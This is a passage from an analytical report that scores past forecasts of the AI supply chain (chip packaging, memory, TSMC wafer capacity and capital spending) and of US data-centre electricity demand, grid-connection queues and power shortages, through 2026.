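| August 2023 (Bajarin) | 2025 | 25,000–30,000 | 65,000–75,000 at year end |
| January 2025 (Bajarin) | End of 2025 | More than 80,000 | 65,000–75,000 |

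Bajarin calculates that the August forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of 2.7 to 3.2, but this is relative to the January 2025 model in the last row, which was itself too high. Compared with the later estimates, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 2.5 if it was for the end of 2025, or about 2 if it was for the year's average. It is still the largest error in the review for a forecast of a physical quantity.

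The forecast that packaging would stop being a bottleneck was a separate mistake. AI companies were using almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity in early 2025, when it was already above 35,000 wafers a month. If the forecaster had underestimated only capacity, the shortage would have ended early, so the forecaster must also have expected demand of no more than about 30,000 wafers a month. Bajarin blames the early arrival of chiplet designs, in which several dies share one package. Those designs need more packaging per chip, as the switch from the H100 to the B200 showed. A buyer who trusted the August forecast would have had no reason to reserve packaging for 2025.

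TSMC's own forecast was more accurate about the date. In September 2023 its then-chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei Asia that the shortage would take about 18 months to resolve and that CoWoS capacity would double by the end of 2024, according to press reports quoted in the forum thread *AI GPU production to be constrained till end of 2024*. Eighteen months later was March 2025, almost exactly when packaging eased, according to Epoch AI's figures. But Liu underestimated the expansion. Capacity grew 2.6 times in 2024 alone, and packaging was still in short supply at the end of that year. Demand also grew faster than he expected, which roughly offset the extra capacity and left his date about right.

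### Memory, switches and rack power

Bajarin separates old forecasts that can be checked against an outcome from those that analysts have only revised. A revision shows that expectations have changed, but the old forecast can't be proved wrong until the outcome is known. How bad the record looks depends on whether revisions are counted as errors.

| What the forecasters predicted | Made | Forecast | Later figure | Kind of evidence |
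|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory revenue, 2024 | Late 2023 | $130 billion | $165 billion | Outcome |
| DRAM and flash revenue, 2025 | 2024 | $206 billion | $230–240 billion | Estimate of a finished year |
| DRAM and flash revenue, 2026 | 2024 | $214 billion | $550–570 billion | Revision |
| DRAM and flash revenue, 2027 | 2024 | $214 billion | $800–850 billion | Revision |
| AI switching revenue, 2027 | June 2023 | $8.5 billion | $15.2 billion | Revision |
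| Average power per rack, 2030 | July 2024 | 40 kW | 120–142 kW in Nvidia's newest racks | Outcome, but a different measure |
| All chip sales, 2025 | January 2024 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion | Outcome |

Forecasts were off by 11% to 27% in the cases where the year is over and the forecast and the outcome measure the same thing. The largest ratios in the review, such as the fourfold gap in 2027 memory revenue, compare one forecast with another. The 2026 memory figure is probably almost as reliable as an outcome by now, given how far DRAM prices have risen, but the 2027 figure could still turn out to be too high.

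Most of the surprise in memory revenue seems to have come from price rather than quantity. For chips as a whole, Bajarin expects shipments to rise by only 25% to 30% between 2025 and 2028, while the average price nearly triples. The memory forecasters of 2024 may therefore have been roughly right about how much memory factories would make. They assumed that prices would settle once the market had recovered from its last slump, in effect forecasting no shortage. They did not allow for AI servers needing more ordinary memory while HBM production took up factory space needed to make it.

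The error in the switching forecast matters less for finding bottlenecks. Analysts raised their 2027 figure by 79% in eleven months, so they had clearly underestimated the market. Yet there is no good evidence that a lack of switches ever limited the number of working AI chips. Suppliers can meet much higher demand than anyone predicted if they expand quickly enough, so a sales forecast can be too low even when there is no shortage.

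The 40 kW rack forecast is harder to score because it was an average for all racks in 2030, while the 120 to 142 kW figures describe Nvidia's most advanced systems in 2026. Most racks in use are older and draw less, so the average could still turn out to be near 40 kW. For someone designing a data centre in 2024, though, the newest racks mattered more than the average, because a hall with power and cooling for 40 kW racks cannot run a 120 kW rack at full load.

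Several of these errors came from how analysts estimated demand. In March 2023 one forecaster assumed that companies would build 40 to 60 large models over the next one to two years, and calculated that this would add $10 billion to $15 billion to the GPU market. The estimate included the chips needed to train models but left out most of those needed to run them for users. A June 2023 forecast put the entire market for AI computing chips at $125 billion in 2027. By early 2026 Nvidia's data-centre business was selling $75.2 billion a quarter, although this includes networking and complete systems.

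Bajarin's selection of forecasts may exaggerate how consistently analysts' forecasts were too low. Creative Strategies sells much higher forecasts today, so it gains if readers conclude that the old ones were too low. The review does include some forecasts that were too high. According to one survey of technology chiefs, nearly all companies would be using AI by the end of 2024, but later surveys found about 30% using it in production.

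### SemiAnalysis's early warnings

SemiAnalysis correctly identified the scarce input more often than the forecasters in Bajarin's review. In *AI Capacity Constraints*, published on 5 July 2023, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) described CoWoS and HBM as the limits on AI chip supply. Three weeks later they called CoWoS the "primary limiting factor" and predicted that GPU shortages would last through the second quarter of 2024.

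They named the right input and, since HBM became the main limit in 2025, also got the order right. Their end date was about nine months too early. The warning, in July 2023, came too late to predict the shortage's start. 3D InCites reported that Nvidia had by then booked 40% of the coming year's CoWoS capacity and was looking for other packaging companies. The warning was still early enough to be useful, because packaging lines are quicker to build than chip factories. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024, so someone who acted on the warning immediately could have affected supply that year.

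SemiAnalysis gave more advance warning about memory. In February 2026 Patel and colleagues wrote that the firm had been warning about memory prices since late 2024. HBM probably became the main limit in mid-2025 and ordinary DRAM ran short late that year, so the warning came six months to a year ahead. That was enough time for a buyer to sign a supply contract, but not for a memory maker to build a factory. The warning was also much better than the 2024 forecast of flat revenue. The late-2024 date comes from SemiAnalysis itself, though, and a firm that sells forecasts is more likely to remind readers of its successes than of its false alarms.

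Chiam and colleagues published their warning about N3 wafers in March 2026, after the shortage had begun and two months after Wei had told investors about it. Because a new fab takes two to three years to build, a warning would have had to come in 2023 or early 2024 to add wafers in 2026. AI chips then used less than a tenth of leading-edge wafers, and an analyst checking the supply chain would have found few signs of strain in wafer supply.

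### TSMC's budget as a forecast

A supplier's capex also reflects a forecast. TSMC will earn back the price of a fab only if customers buy its wafers for years, so its budget is better evidence of its expectations than its managers' remarks, which vary with the occasion. In June 2026, Wei told reporters that supply was "a little bit tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Six weeks later, Wei told investors that packaging was limiting customers' growth.

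TSMC's capex was about $30 billion in 2023, $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay from early 2026, argues that chips were short in 2026 because capex fell in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT came out. The fall in 2024 was only about half a billion dollars, so capex was essentially flat that year, but cloud companies were sharply increasing their own spending at the time.

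| Year | TSMC's capex | Revenue | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122 billion | 34% |
| 2026, as planned in January | $52–56 billion | $159 billion | 34% |
| 2026, as planned in October | $60–64 billion | $176 billion | 35% |

The revenue figures for 2024 and 2026 are calculated from TSMC's stated growth rates, and the shares for 2026 use the midpoint of the capex range. Capex stayed close to a third of revenue throughout, even as TSMC became much more confident about AI. Three years is a short record, but it suggests that TSMC's budget follows current sales at least as closely as it follows any forecast of demand. If so, TSMC will tend to build too little whenever demand is accelerating, because its factories open two to three years after the sales that paid for them.

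Asked in January 2026 whether demand for AI was real, Wei answered, "I'm also very nervous about it", and said that investing $52 billion to $56 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. Wei had spent three or four months questioning cloud companies, which provided evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and had checked that they could afford their orders.

The cloud companies also told Wei that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. They said they had planned their power supplies five or six years earlier and that Wei should not worry about anything other than silicon. Wei agreed that wafers, not power, were the limit at that point. The cloud companies had an interest in saying this, since they wanted TSMC to build more fabs, but TSMC had also looked into turbines, racks and cooling systems and found no problem.

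Wei expected the new spending to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with the gap narrowing in 2028 or 2029. In the meantime, TSMC would try to get more out of its existing fabs. This worked better than the company expected. In January it forecast that revenue would grow by close to 30% in 2026. It raised the forecast to slightly above 40% in July and to 44% in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The increase since January is worth about $17 billion in sales, none of which came from fabs that TSMC started that year. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices, but wafer supply still seems to have been more flexible in the short run than a lead time of two to three years suggests.

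TSMC's long-range forecast went out of date just as fast. In January the company expected revenue to grow by about 25% a year from 2024 to 2029. After growth of 36% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, it would need only 16% a year from 2027 to 2029 to meet that forecast. When an analyst asked in July for a new growth rate for AI chips, Wei would only say that it was "stronger and stronger and stronger".

The companies that make TSMC's machines faced even larger revisions. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 equipment purchases to 1.5 times the end-of-2025 level in the first quarter, and to 1.9 times that level by July. TSMC's capex budget rose by only about 15% over the same months, probably because TSMC orders machines well before it pays for them, so much of the spending would appear in later budgets. Analysts expect capex to rise,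 with an average forecast of $75 billion for 2027 and a forecast of $90 billion from the bank UBS, according to 张. A toolmaker that expanded in line with TSMC's first forecast would have had about half the capacity that TSMC wanted seven months later.

### Did suppliers misjudge demand, or refuse the risk?

SemiAnalysis attributes the wafer shortage to TSMC underestimating demand for years, and says the company would need at least two more years to catch up, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. TSMC's repeated revisions support this explanation, as do its customers' own mistakes. Stratechery quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta kept building for what it thought was an aggressive assumption and then found that it could use more. If buyers underestimated their own needs, their orders would have been too low whether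 or not TSMC believed them.

Stratechery prefers the other explanation, that TSMC was behaving rationally. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are in its factories, and those costs do not fall when orders do. Too much capacity would also push down TSMC's prices for years. By building less, TSMC avoids this risk but leaves cloud companies with a different one, that they will lose revenue because they cannot get chips.

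A supplier gains from building too little when unused capacity would lose it more money than missed sales would. Suppose a wafer sells for $20,000 and costs $8,000, nearly all of it for a factory that the supplier must pay for whether or not it runs. Capacity for one unsold wafer loses $8,000, while a missed sale loses $12,000 in profit. The supplier should keep adding capacity until the chance that the last wafer goes unsold reaches 60%, where the expected loss (0.6 × $8,000) equals the expected gain (0.4 × $12,000). With margins this high, it should build more than it expects to sell.

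A supplier should build less if its customers have nowhere else to go. Suppose three-quarters of those who cannot get a wafer wait and buy it later. A missed sale then costs the supplier only $3,000 on average, and it should stop building when the chance of an unsold wafer reaches 27%. Even if it knew the odds exactly, it would choose a capacity that left it short almost three times out of four. TSMC is much closer to this case because it has so few rivals at the leading edge. Being short of capacity has also been profitable for TSMC. Its gross margin rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and in January its finance chief named high use of its factories as the first reason, after prices, for its profitability.

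The memory industry's history shows why a supplier might fear overbuilding even when it has strong rivals. If demand is 20% above supply and three memory makers each build enough to fill the gap, supply will have grown by 60% two or three years later. Prices then collapse, and the makers stop building until the next shortage. Patel and colleagues, who predicted the current boom, call these cycles inevitable. The forecasters of late 2023 expected an ordinary recovery and then a plateau, partly because they had just watched one of these slumps. Their reasoning was sound for most of the industry's past, but it failed this time because AI demand kept growing after the point at which earlier recoveries had levelled off.

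Some orders placed during a shortage may be hoarding, which increases the risk of overbuilding. In *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, Burch (2026) argues that AI companies such as OpenAI have been buying more memory than they seem to need, and that they might gain from a shortage that keeps AI models from running on people's own devices. The first claim is plausible, since DRAM buyers have over-ordered in past shortages. The second is speculative, and the increase in memory needed for AI servers is enough to explain a shortage without a deliberate plan. But if even part of the first claim is right, a memory maker that built enough capacity to fill every order would end up with too much.

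For 2023 and 2024, misjudgement seems a better explanation than restraint. Suppliers, customers and independent analysts all underestimated demand, and the analysts had no factories at risk. TSMC's flat budget is also weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because it covered phones, PCs and cars as well as AI. TSMC says its non-AI markets only bottomed out and began a mild recovery in 2025, so it could have spent more on AI each year without raising its total spending.

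TSMC's restraint in spending explains more of what happened in 2026. In January Wei already expected the shortage to last until at least 2028. TSMC could have afforded to spend more, since it ended September with about $126 billion in cash and securities, but it kept its budget near a third of revenue. In October it forecast that supply would be even tighter in 2027 and left the budget unchanged, although by then a shortage of equipment may have stopped it from spending much faster.

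The cause matters because better forecasts would have helped only if suppliers had misjudged demand. A supplier that knows about a shortage and still chooses not to build will change its mind only if someone else takes on the risk, as customers do when they pay for capacity in advance, or if a rival could take its business. Stratechery argues that only competition will work. The evidence since then is mixed. TSMC raised its budget in July, but Morningstar attributes this to cloud companies' larger spending plans for 2027. In October Wei said that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others, which suggests that the company was at least thinking about competitors such as Intel and Samsung.

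*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), a September analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raised the possibility that the memory shortage would end in overcapacity. In July, Wei was confident that demand would be strong until 2029 or 2030, but "not very sure" whether it would dip before then. Much of TSMC's new capacity will open in 2028 and 2029, and a dip in those years would make the company's caution in 2023 and 2024 look much wiser than it does now.

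## Electricity forecasts, and whether power became the limit

Forecasts of chip supply have mostly been too low, but forecasts of the electricity that computers need were much too high in 1999 and too low in 2016. Recent electricity forecasts differ so much that some must be wrong. Many forecasters have predicted that power would become the limit on AI. A shortage of power held back particular sites and companies, most clearly in Northern Virginia, but it probably did not determine the total amount of AI computing in the United States in any year up to 2026.

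### The false alarm of 1999

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the Internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that computers and chips of all kinds used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the digital economy within ten years. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article with the letters and emails that followed it.

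Huber and Mills multiplied the number of devices by the power each drew and the hours it ran. Their largest errors were in the power figures. They assumed that a typical PC with its peripherals drew 1,000 watts, but *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002) put the figure at about 200. It also cited measurements in which most routers drew 40 watts or less, where Mills had assumed 1,000. By December 1999, a memo from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had already cut the Internet estimate by a factor of about eight (*Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*, 1999). That left the Internet using roughly 1% of American electricity, and all office equipment about 3%.

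Mills replied that his model gave 6% for all computers in 1995, close to a government survey's 4% for computers in commercial buildings alone. The comparison was a reasonable check on the model's starting point, but not on the 13% for 1999. According to Koomey and colleagues, Mills reached that total by misreading one of their earlier articles and adding five percentage points to the 8% for the Internet.

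Simple arithmetic could have shown that the forecast that computers would use half of American electricity by 2010 was implausible. Koomey and colleagues started from the government's projection of total electricity use and calculated that computers' use would have to grow by almost 15% a year for 11 years, while all other use fell by about a third despite growth in households and industry. Measured demand was also evidence against the forecast, since American electricity use grew more slowly in the late 1990s than in the years before, although the economy grew faster.

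Five investment banks repeated the figures anyway, and at least one generator maker considered changing its strategy before Koomey showed it the measured data. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, blames such claims for hundreds of unneeded power plants. Companies built more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, but the *Forbes* article can have been only one of several causes. California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 made a national shortage seem plausible to people who had never read the article.

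### Flat demand in the 2010s

Electricity use by US data centres grew by nearly 90% between 2000 and 2005, by 24% in the next five years, and by only 4% from 2010 to 2014, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Companies were moving their servers out of back rooms and into large cloud facilities, which cooled them more efficiently and kept them busier. New servers also did more work per watt and drew less power when idle.

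Axios' *Study* (2020) reports the same pattern worldwide, with data centres' computing growing by 550% between 2010 and 2018 while their electricity use grew by 6%, to 205 TWh. The energy used per unit of computing therefore fell by about 84%, or 20% a year. A forecast that assumed electricity use would grow as fast as computing would have been too high by a factor of six.

In 2016, Berkeley Lab forecast that electricity use by American data centres would remain nearly flat, rising from 70 TWh in 2014 to 73 TWh in 2020. In its other scenarios, use fell. The laboratory now estimates that use was only about 60 TWh in 2014 but had reached 76 TWh by 2018. That is growth of about a quarter in four years, compared with the 4% forecast over six. The forecasters had not allowed for servers built around graphics chips for AI, which became numerous enough to matter in 2017.

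An earlier report in the series had made the opposite mistake. It raised the possibility of another doubling by 2011, just as growth was slowing, according to slides published by ELI, an environmental law institute. Both reports described the recent trend accurately but projected it past the point where it changed. Some of the same researchers were more careful in Northwestern University's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020). They said that efficiency gains could continue for several more years but warned that energy use might rise sharply later in the decade.

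Later forecasters drew different lessons from the two episodes. Berkeley Lab kept its method of counting equipment and added AI servers. Lovins, who had argued with Mills in 1999, thought in 2025 that the same kind of bubble was forming. He estimated that data centres could plausibly account for about a quarter of the growth in American electricity use through the rest of the decade, and pointed out that their share of national use had barely moved in 2024. In 2025 they accounted for about half of that growth, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. One year of data does not show whether Lovins is right about the decade, but the comparison with 1999 is weaker than it looks. Huber and Mills were wrong about how much electricity computers were using at the time, whereas Lovins and the forecasters he criticises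 roughly agree on current use and disagree only about growth.

### Forecasts that count servers

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates electricity use from server shipments. It subtracts servers past their working life, multiplies the rest by their average power, and adds cooling and other loads in the building. For example, a million AI servers averaging 5 kilowatts each, with another 20% for cooling and losses, would use 53 TWh a year (1 million × 5 kW × 1.2 × 8,760 hours).

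American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 by this method, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. For 2028 the team forecast 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7% to 12.0%. The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how many AI chips will ship and how heavily their owners will use them. In a talk on the results, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith (2025) said that forecasters looking three or four years ahead can use data on chip orders and buildings under construction, but that longer forecasts are much more speculative.

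In their June update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the earlier range. Market analysts had lowered their counts of the chips shipped in 2023 and 2024, and the team had changed its assumptions about the power of servers that run finished models. The central forecast is now 464 TWh for 2028 and 649 TWh for 2030, with a 2030 range of 521 to 843 TWh. If servers running finished models are busier and use more power while idle than the team assumes, the 2030 figure rises to 782 TWh with no extra equipment.

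Berkeley Lab estimated the 2024 figure from chip shipments rather than from metered electricity use. The model counts a chip as running once it has shipped, so the estimate would include electricity for chips still sitting in a warehouse waiting for power. The forecasts also leave out any future shortage of grid power. The numbers therefore estimate how much power the chips would need, but do not measure whether they received it.

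Total electricity demand gives a rough check that does not depend on chip counts. American demand grew by 2% in 2025, or about 80 TWh, and data centres accounted for about half of the increase. Adding 40 TWh to Berkeley Lab's figure for 2024 gives about 230 TWh for 2025. Data centre use would then have to grow by 12% a year to reach the bottom of the 2024 report's range in 2028, which looks easy, and by 36% a year to reach the top, which looks unlikely.

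The IEA's forecast has changed less. In 2025 it expected data centres worldwide to use about 945 TWh in 2030 (PV Tech, *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*). A year later, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it estimated that they used 485 TWh in 2025 and forecast 950 TWh for 2030. Demand rose by 17% in 2025 and needs to grow by only about 14% a year to meet that forecast. At data centres that focus on AI, it rose by 50% (Jones, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). If demand at these centres keeps growing at close to that rate, the world total in 2030 will be well above 950 TWh, because they will make up a larger share of it each year.

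The IEA and Berkeley Lab used similar methods, but the IEA's 2025 forecast for the United States in 2030 was about 430 TWh, a third below Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about chip shipments. Electricity forecasters in effect rely on chip analysts' forecasts, so errors in those forecasts carry over into their own.

### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* estimated that AI in the United States would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. One of its two methods was to compare outside forecasts of AI's power needs in that year. SemiAnalysis had forecast 56 GW for the United States, excluding cooling. RAND had projected 117 GW worldwide, and the United States accounted for almost half of the world's data-centre power use.

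The second method started from the power needed for a single training run. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data centre for one run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. If four or five American companies each need 5 GW, training takes 20 to 25 GW. Running the finished models would take at least as much again, for a total of 40 to 50 GW or more. Both methods assume that computing keeps growing at its recent pace, so they are less independent than they look.

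The 50 GW figure is also partly a target. Anthropic describes it as what the country must be ready to supply to keep its lead, and the company was asking the government for faster permits. Even so, the figure may be about right. If data centres use half of their connected capacity on average, Berkeley Lab's 464 TWh for 2028 would need about 106 GW of grid connections, and AI would account for much of that. A 2023 forecast by Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, has fared worse. It put AI's worldwide need in 2028 at 14 to 19 GW, and within two years other forecasters had raised the figure to between 80 and 117 GW.

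### Connection queues and phantom load

Grid operators and utilities also make forecasts, many of which start from requests to connect to the grid. A company that wants grid power for a data centre applies to the utility or grid operator, whose engineers model the grid at its busiest hour with the new site added. If any line or transformer would overload, they work out the necessary upgrades and their cost. If the applicant decides to go ahead, the engineers design the connection, the two sides sign an agreement, and the utility starts building. Power plants go through a similar process in a separate queue. Their median wait rose from less than 20 months for those connected in 2005 to 55 months by 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

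Most operators take requests in the order they arrive and charge little for a place, which encourages developers to apply early and to submit several requests. Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data centre and applies to four utilities because it does not know which can connect it first. Each utility adds 500 MW to its forecast, so together they plan for 2,000 MW, even though each has counted its own queue correctly. Chip buyers create phantom orders in the same way when they order from several suppliers at once.

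Withdrawals slow the queue for everyone else. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for may not be built, and engineers have to study the projects behind it again. In one extreme case, a second study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running. Longer and less predictable waits encourage more speculative applications, which make the waits longer still. Operators have started to ask for larger deposits, proof of land and disclosure of duplicate requests, but the backlog has kept growing.

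Texas shows how inflated requests for grid connections can be. Data centres' requests to ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, rose from 41 GW in February 2025 to 143.5 GW in October. According to Works in Progress, applicants have withdrawn 72% of connection requests made in the United States since 2000. At that rate, about 40 GW of the Texas requests would remain. Most of the withdrawn and completed requests probably came from power plants, so the share for data centres could be quite different.

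Chipmakers could not supply enough chips by 2030 to fill all the data centres that have requested grid connections in Texas, even if ERCOT connected every one. Berkeley Lab's central forecast implies that American data centres will need about 148 GW of grid connections in 2030, up from about 44 GW in 2024. The requests in Texas alone exceed that growth for the whole country.

The requests in operators' queues affect what they plan for, though operators do not simply add them up. Lovins reports that ERCOT expected peak demand to reach 148 GW in 2030, 73% above its 2023 record. The record rose only slightly, to 85.9 GW in August 2024, and was not broken in the summer of 2025. Peaks depend on the weather, so this is weak evidence against the forecast, but demand would now have to grow very fast to reach 148 GW in 2030.

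| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | 2016 | 73 TWh in the US in 2020 | 76 TWh by 2018 |
| Berkeley Lab | December 2024 | 325–580 TWh in the US in 2028 | About 230 TWh in 2025 |
| IEA | 2025 | 945 TWh worldwide in 2030 | 485 TWh in 2025 |
| Schneider Electric | 2023 | 14–19 GW for AI worldwide in 2028 | Later forecasts of 80–117 GW |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | At least 50 GW for US AI in 2028 | About 44 GW for all US data centres in 2024 |
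| ERCOT | By early 2025 | 148 GW peak in 2030 | 85.9 GW record through 2025 |

Some customers have told utilities that their forecasts are too high. Georgia's main utility projected that data centres would account for 80% of its growth in electricity sales to 2028, and in 2024 five technology companies challenged that outlook. The three main American credit-rating agencies also warned that year that actual loads could be well below those announced. In Virginia the local utility reported contracts for about 40 GW of new data centres, roughly eight times the existing data-centre load. Contracts are stronger evidence than requests, but SemiAnalysis's data on individual projects suggested somewhat more than 20 GW in the region by 2030.

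A forecast that overstates demand can raise electricity prices before anyone builds anything. PJM, the largest American grid operator, covers an area from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, and buys generating capacity in advance to match the demand it projects. In 2025 it could not buy enough. The cost of its auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. If part of the projected demand never arrives, customers will have paid more than they needed to. Slow connections for new power plants also raised the cost. Works in Progress reports that the auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had been in its queue for years.

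### Four shortages with one name

People who say AI is short of power may mean that there are too few power plants, that a site cannot get a grid connection, that manufacturers cannot deliver turbines or transformers, or that no finished building is ready for the chips. These problems have different remedies. For example, a new power plant does not help a data centre that is waiting for an engineer to study its application for a grid connection.

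| What is short | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Generation | As little as a year to build a gas plant, once it has a turbine |
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years for data centres in Northern Virginia |
| Equipment | About 3 years for American-made transformers; past 2028 for gas turbines ordered in 2025 |
| Finished buildings | Up to 2 years to build a gigawatt-scale site, after permits |

Whether the United States is short of generation depends on the hour. In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (March 2025), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argued that it is short when demand peaks. American power plants' rated capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of the growth was wind and solar, which may produce little at those times. The grid operator PJM counts a gas plant at 78% of its rated capacity, wind at 34% and solar at 13%, so supplying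 one more gigawatt at the peak takes about 1.3 GW of gas plants or 7.7 GW of solar panels. Counted this way, U.S. capacity had not grown since 2010, and CSIS concluded that there was effectively none to spare.

Works in Progress, by contrast, says that the country has enough electricity but cannot get it to the data centres. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity stood idle for half the hours in 2024. Both can be right, because CSIS is describing the few busiest hours of the year and Works in Progress is describing nearly all the others. A data centre that could switch to batteries or slow its work during the busiest hours would avoid most of the generation problem.

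Grid planners generally assume that every large customer will draw its full load at the busiest moment, according to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, by Arushi Sharma Frank, who also advises companies that sell flexible power systems to data centres. Planners therefore require upgrades for a peak that may never come. Frank proposes connecting sites sooner if they accept binding limits on their peak use. Planners have reason to be cautious, because they cannot yet verify how a data centre will behave in an emergency. But if contracts and meters can solve that problem, planning rules will turn out to have caused some of the shortage.

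### The case that power was already the limit

CSIS said in March 2025 that electricity was the binding constraint on American computing, and that hyperscalers could not get enough of it for the chips they already had. Idle chips would be the best evidence of this, but CSIS does not say how many there were or name any company that had them. Its other evidence is that developers cared more about how soon they could get power than about its price, and were moving to states with few data centres. SemiAnalysis expected data-centre capacity to more than double in 29 states.

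The heads of AI companies made similar statements. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy. Satya Nadella's remarks in late 2025 about Microsoft's chips are the most specific, but he said he lacked finished buildings close to power, which could mean a shortage of electricity, grid connections or construction crews.

xAI's data centre in Memphis is the clearest single case. When it opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site and ran partly off the grid for months while the utility improved the connection. Without the turbines, a lack of grid power would have left nearly all of the chips idle. With them, the company could start work and pay more for its electricity.

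### Whether buyers could pay their way out

Researchers at Epoch AI, among others, have argued that other companies can do the same with gas, solar panels and batteries, although Epoch AI found in 2024 that power would be the first input to limit scaling. They argue that electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will draw about 1.2 GW and cost at least $40 billion. Spread over five years, the working life that Berkeley Lab assumes for AI servers, that is $8 billion a year. At full load the campus would use about 10.5 TWh a year. If on-site power cost $60 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, which would roughly double many industrial bills, the extra cost would be about $630 million a year, or 8% of that $8 billion. A company that expected to earn back its investment would pay that to avoid waiting even one year for a grid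 connection.

The weak point of on-site gas power is the wait for turbines. By early 2025 the main turbine makers had orders stretching past 2028, and CSIS expected a plant ordered then to start running in 2030 or later. A buyer who gives up on waiting for the grid may end up waiting for turbines instead. AI companies can get around the delay by outbidding other customers for turbines, renting portable generators or using smaller engines, but this will get harder as more of them try. Solar panels and batteries are quicker to get. American developers installed a record 30 GW of solar in 2024, and Texas went from almost no battery storage in 2020 to 8.6 GW in 2025. A site that relied on solar and batteries alone would need a great deal of land and storage to run through the night and cloudy weeks, so most would keep some gas.

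By 2026, 62% of data centres were considering off-grid power, according to Works in Progress. This makes earlier warnings harder to score. If a site's owner solved its power problem by buying turbines, a warning about the grid connection was right, but a forecast that power would limit computing was still wrong, unless the owner bought the turbines because of the warning.

### Where and when power bound

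Power shortages are more local than chip shortages. An AI chip can be shipped to any data centre in the country, but spare electricity in Texas cannot supply one in Virginia. Power can therefore limit many sites while the supply of chips limits the industry as a whole.

| Place and date | What was short | Was power the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis, 2024 | Grid connection | Yes, until xAI installed turbines |
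| Northern Virginia, 2025 | Grid connection | Yes, for new sites |
| Microsoft, late 2025 | Finished buildings with power | Yes, by its chief executive's account |
| Texas, 2025 | Connections, though faster than elsewhere | Probably not for the state as a whole |
| All US AI computing, 2025–2026 | Several inputs at once | Probably not |

Texas connects new power plants faster than other states because its main grid operator, ERCOT, lets them start before it has finished upgrading the grid, provided they cut their output when lines are full. This is one reason developers have gone there. But ERCOT forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

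The strongest evidence against a nationwide power limit is that buyers kept ordering chips. In 2025 AI chip designers used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and in 2026 TSMC was rationing wafers. If most customers had lacked the power to run the chips they had, they would have had little use for more, and less reason to pay in advance for new memory lines. Some buyers order early to keep their place in the queue, so this evidence doesn't rule out a few idle chips, but a large national stockpile would be hard to reconcile with such strong demand.

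By 2026, cloud companies had told TSMC's C.C. Wei that silicon, not power, was short. Smith and colleagues, who study electricity and don't sell chips, also described the AI chip market as limited by the supply of dies. CSIS wrote a year earlier, so its account could in principle be right as well, but packaging and memory were already short in 2025.

Power was still getting scarcer. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes tightening bottlenecks, although they did not lead the agency to lower its forecast for 2030. In November 2026 the IEA warned that investment in data centres was pushing grids towards their limits, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese news report. It equates the power demand of fewer than 100 projects with Britain's peak demand. The warning applies if companies build everything they have planned, and the queues show that plans can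 far exceed what will be built.

Anthropic's warning was more useful than CSIS's, even though Anthropic claimed less. Anthropic said that infrastructure might start to limit American AI significantly in 2028, estimated the size of the problem, and listed the permits and connections that developers would need by 2026 to open on time. The warning came three years ahead, which was enough time to build a data centre or order a transformer, but not to build a new long-distance transmission line, which takes more than ten years on average. CSIS said that the shortage had already arrived, which was probably wrong for the country as a whole and left readers much less time to act.

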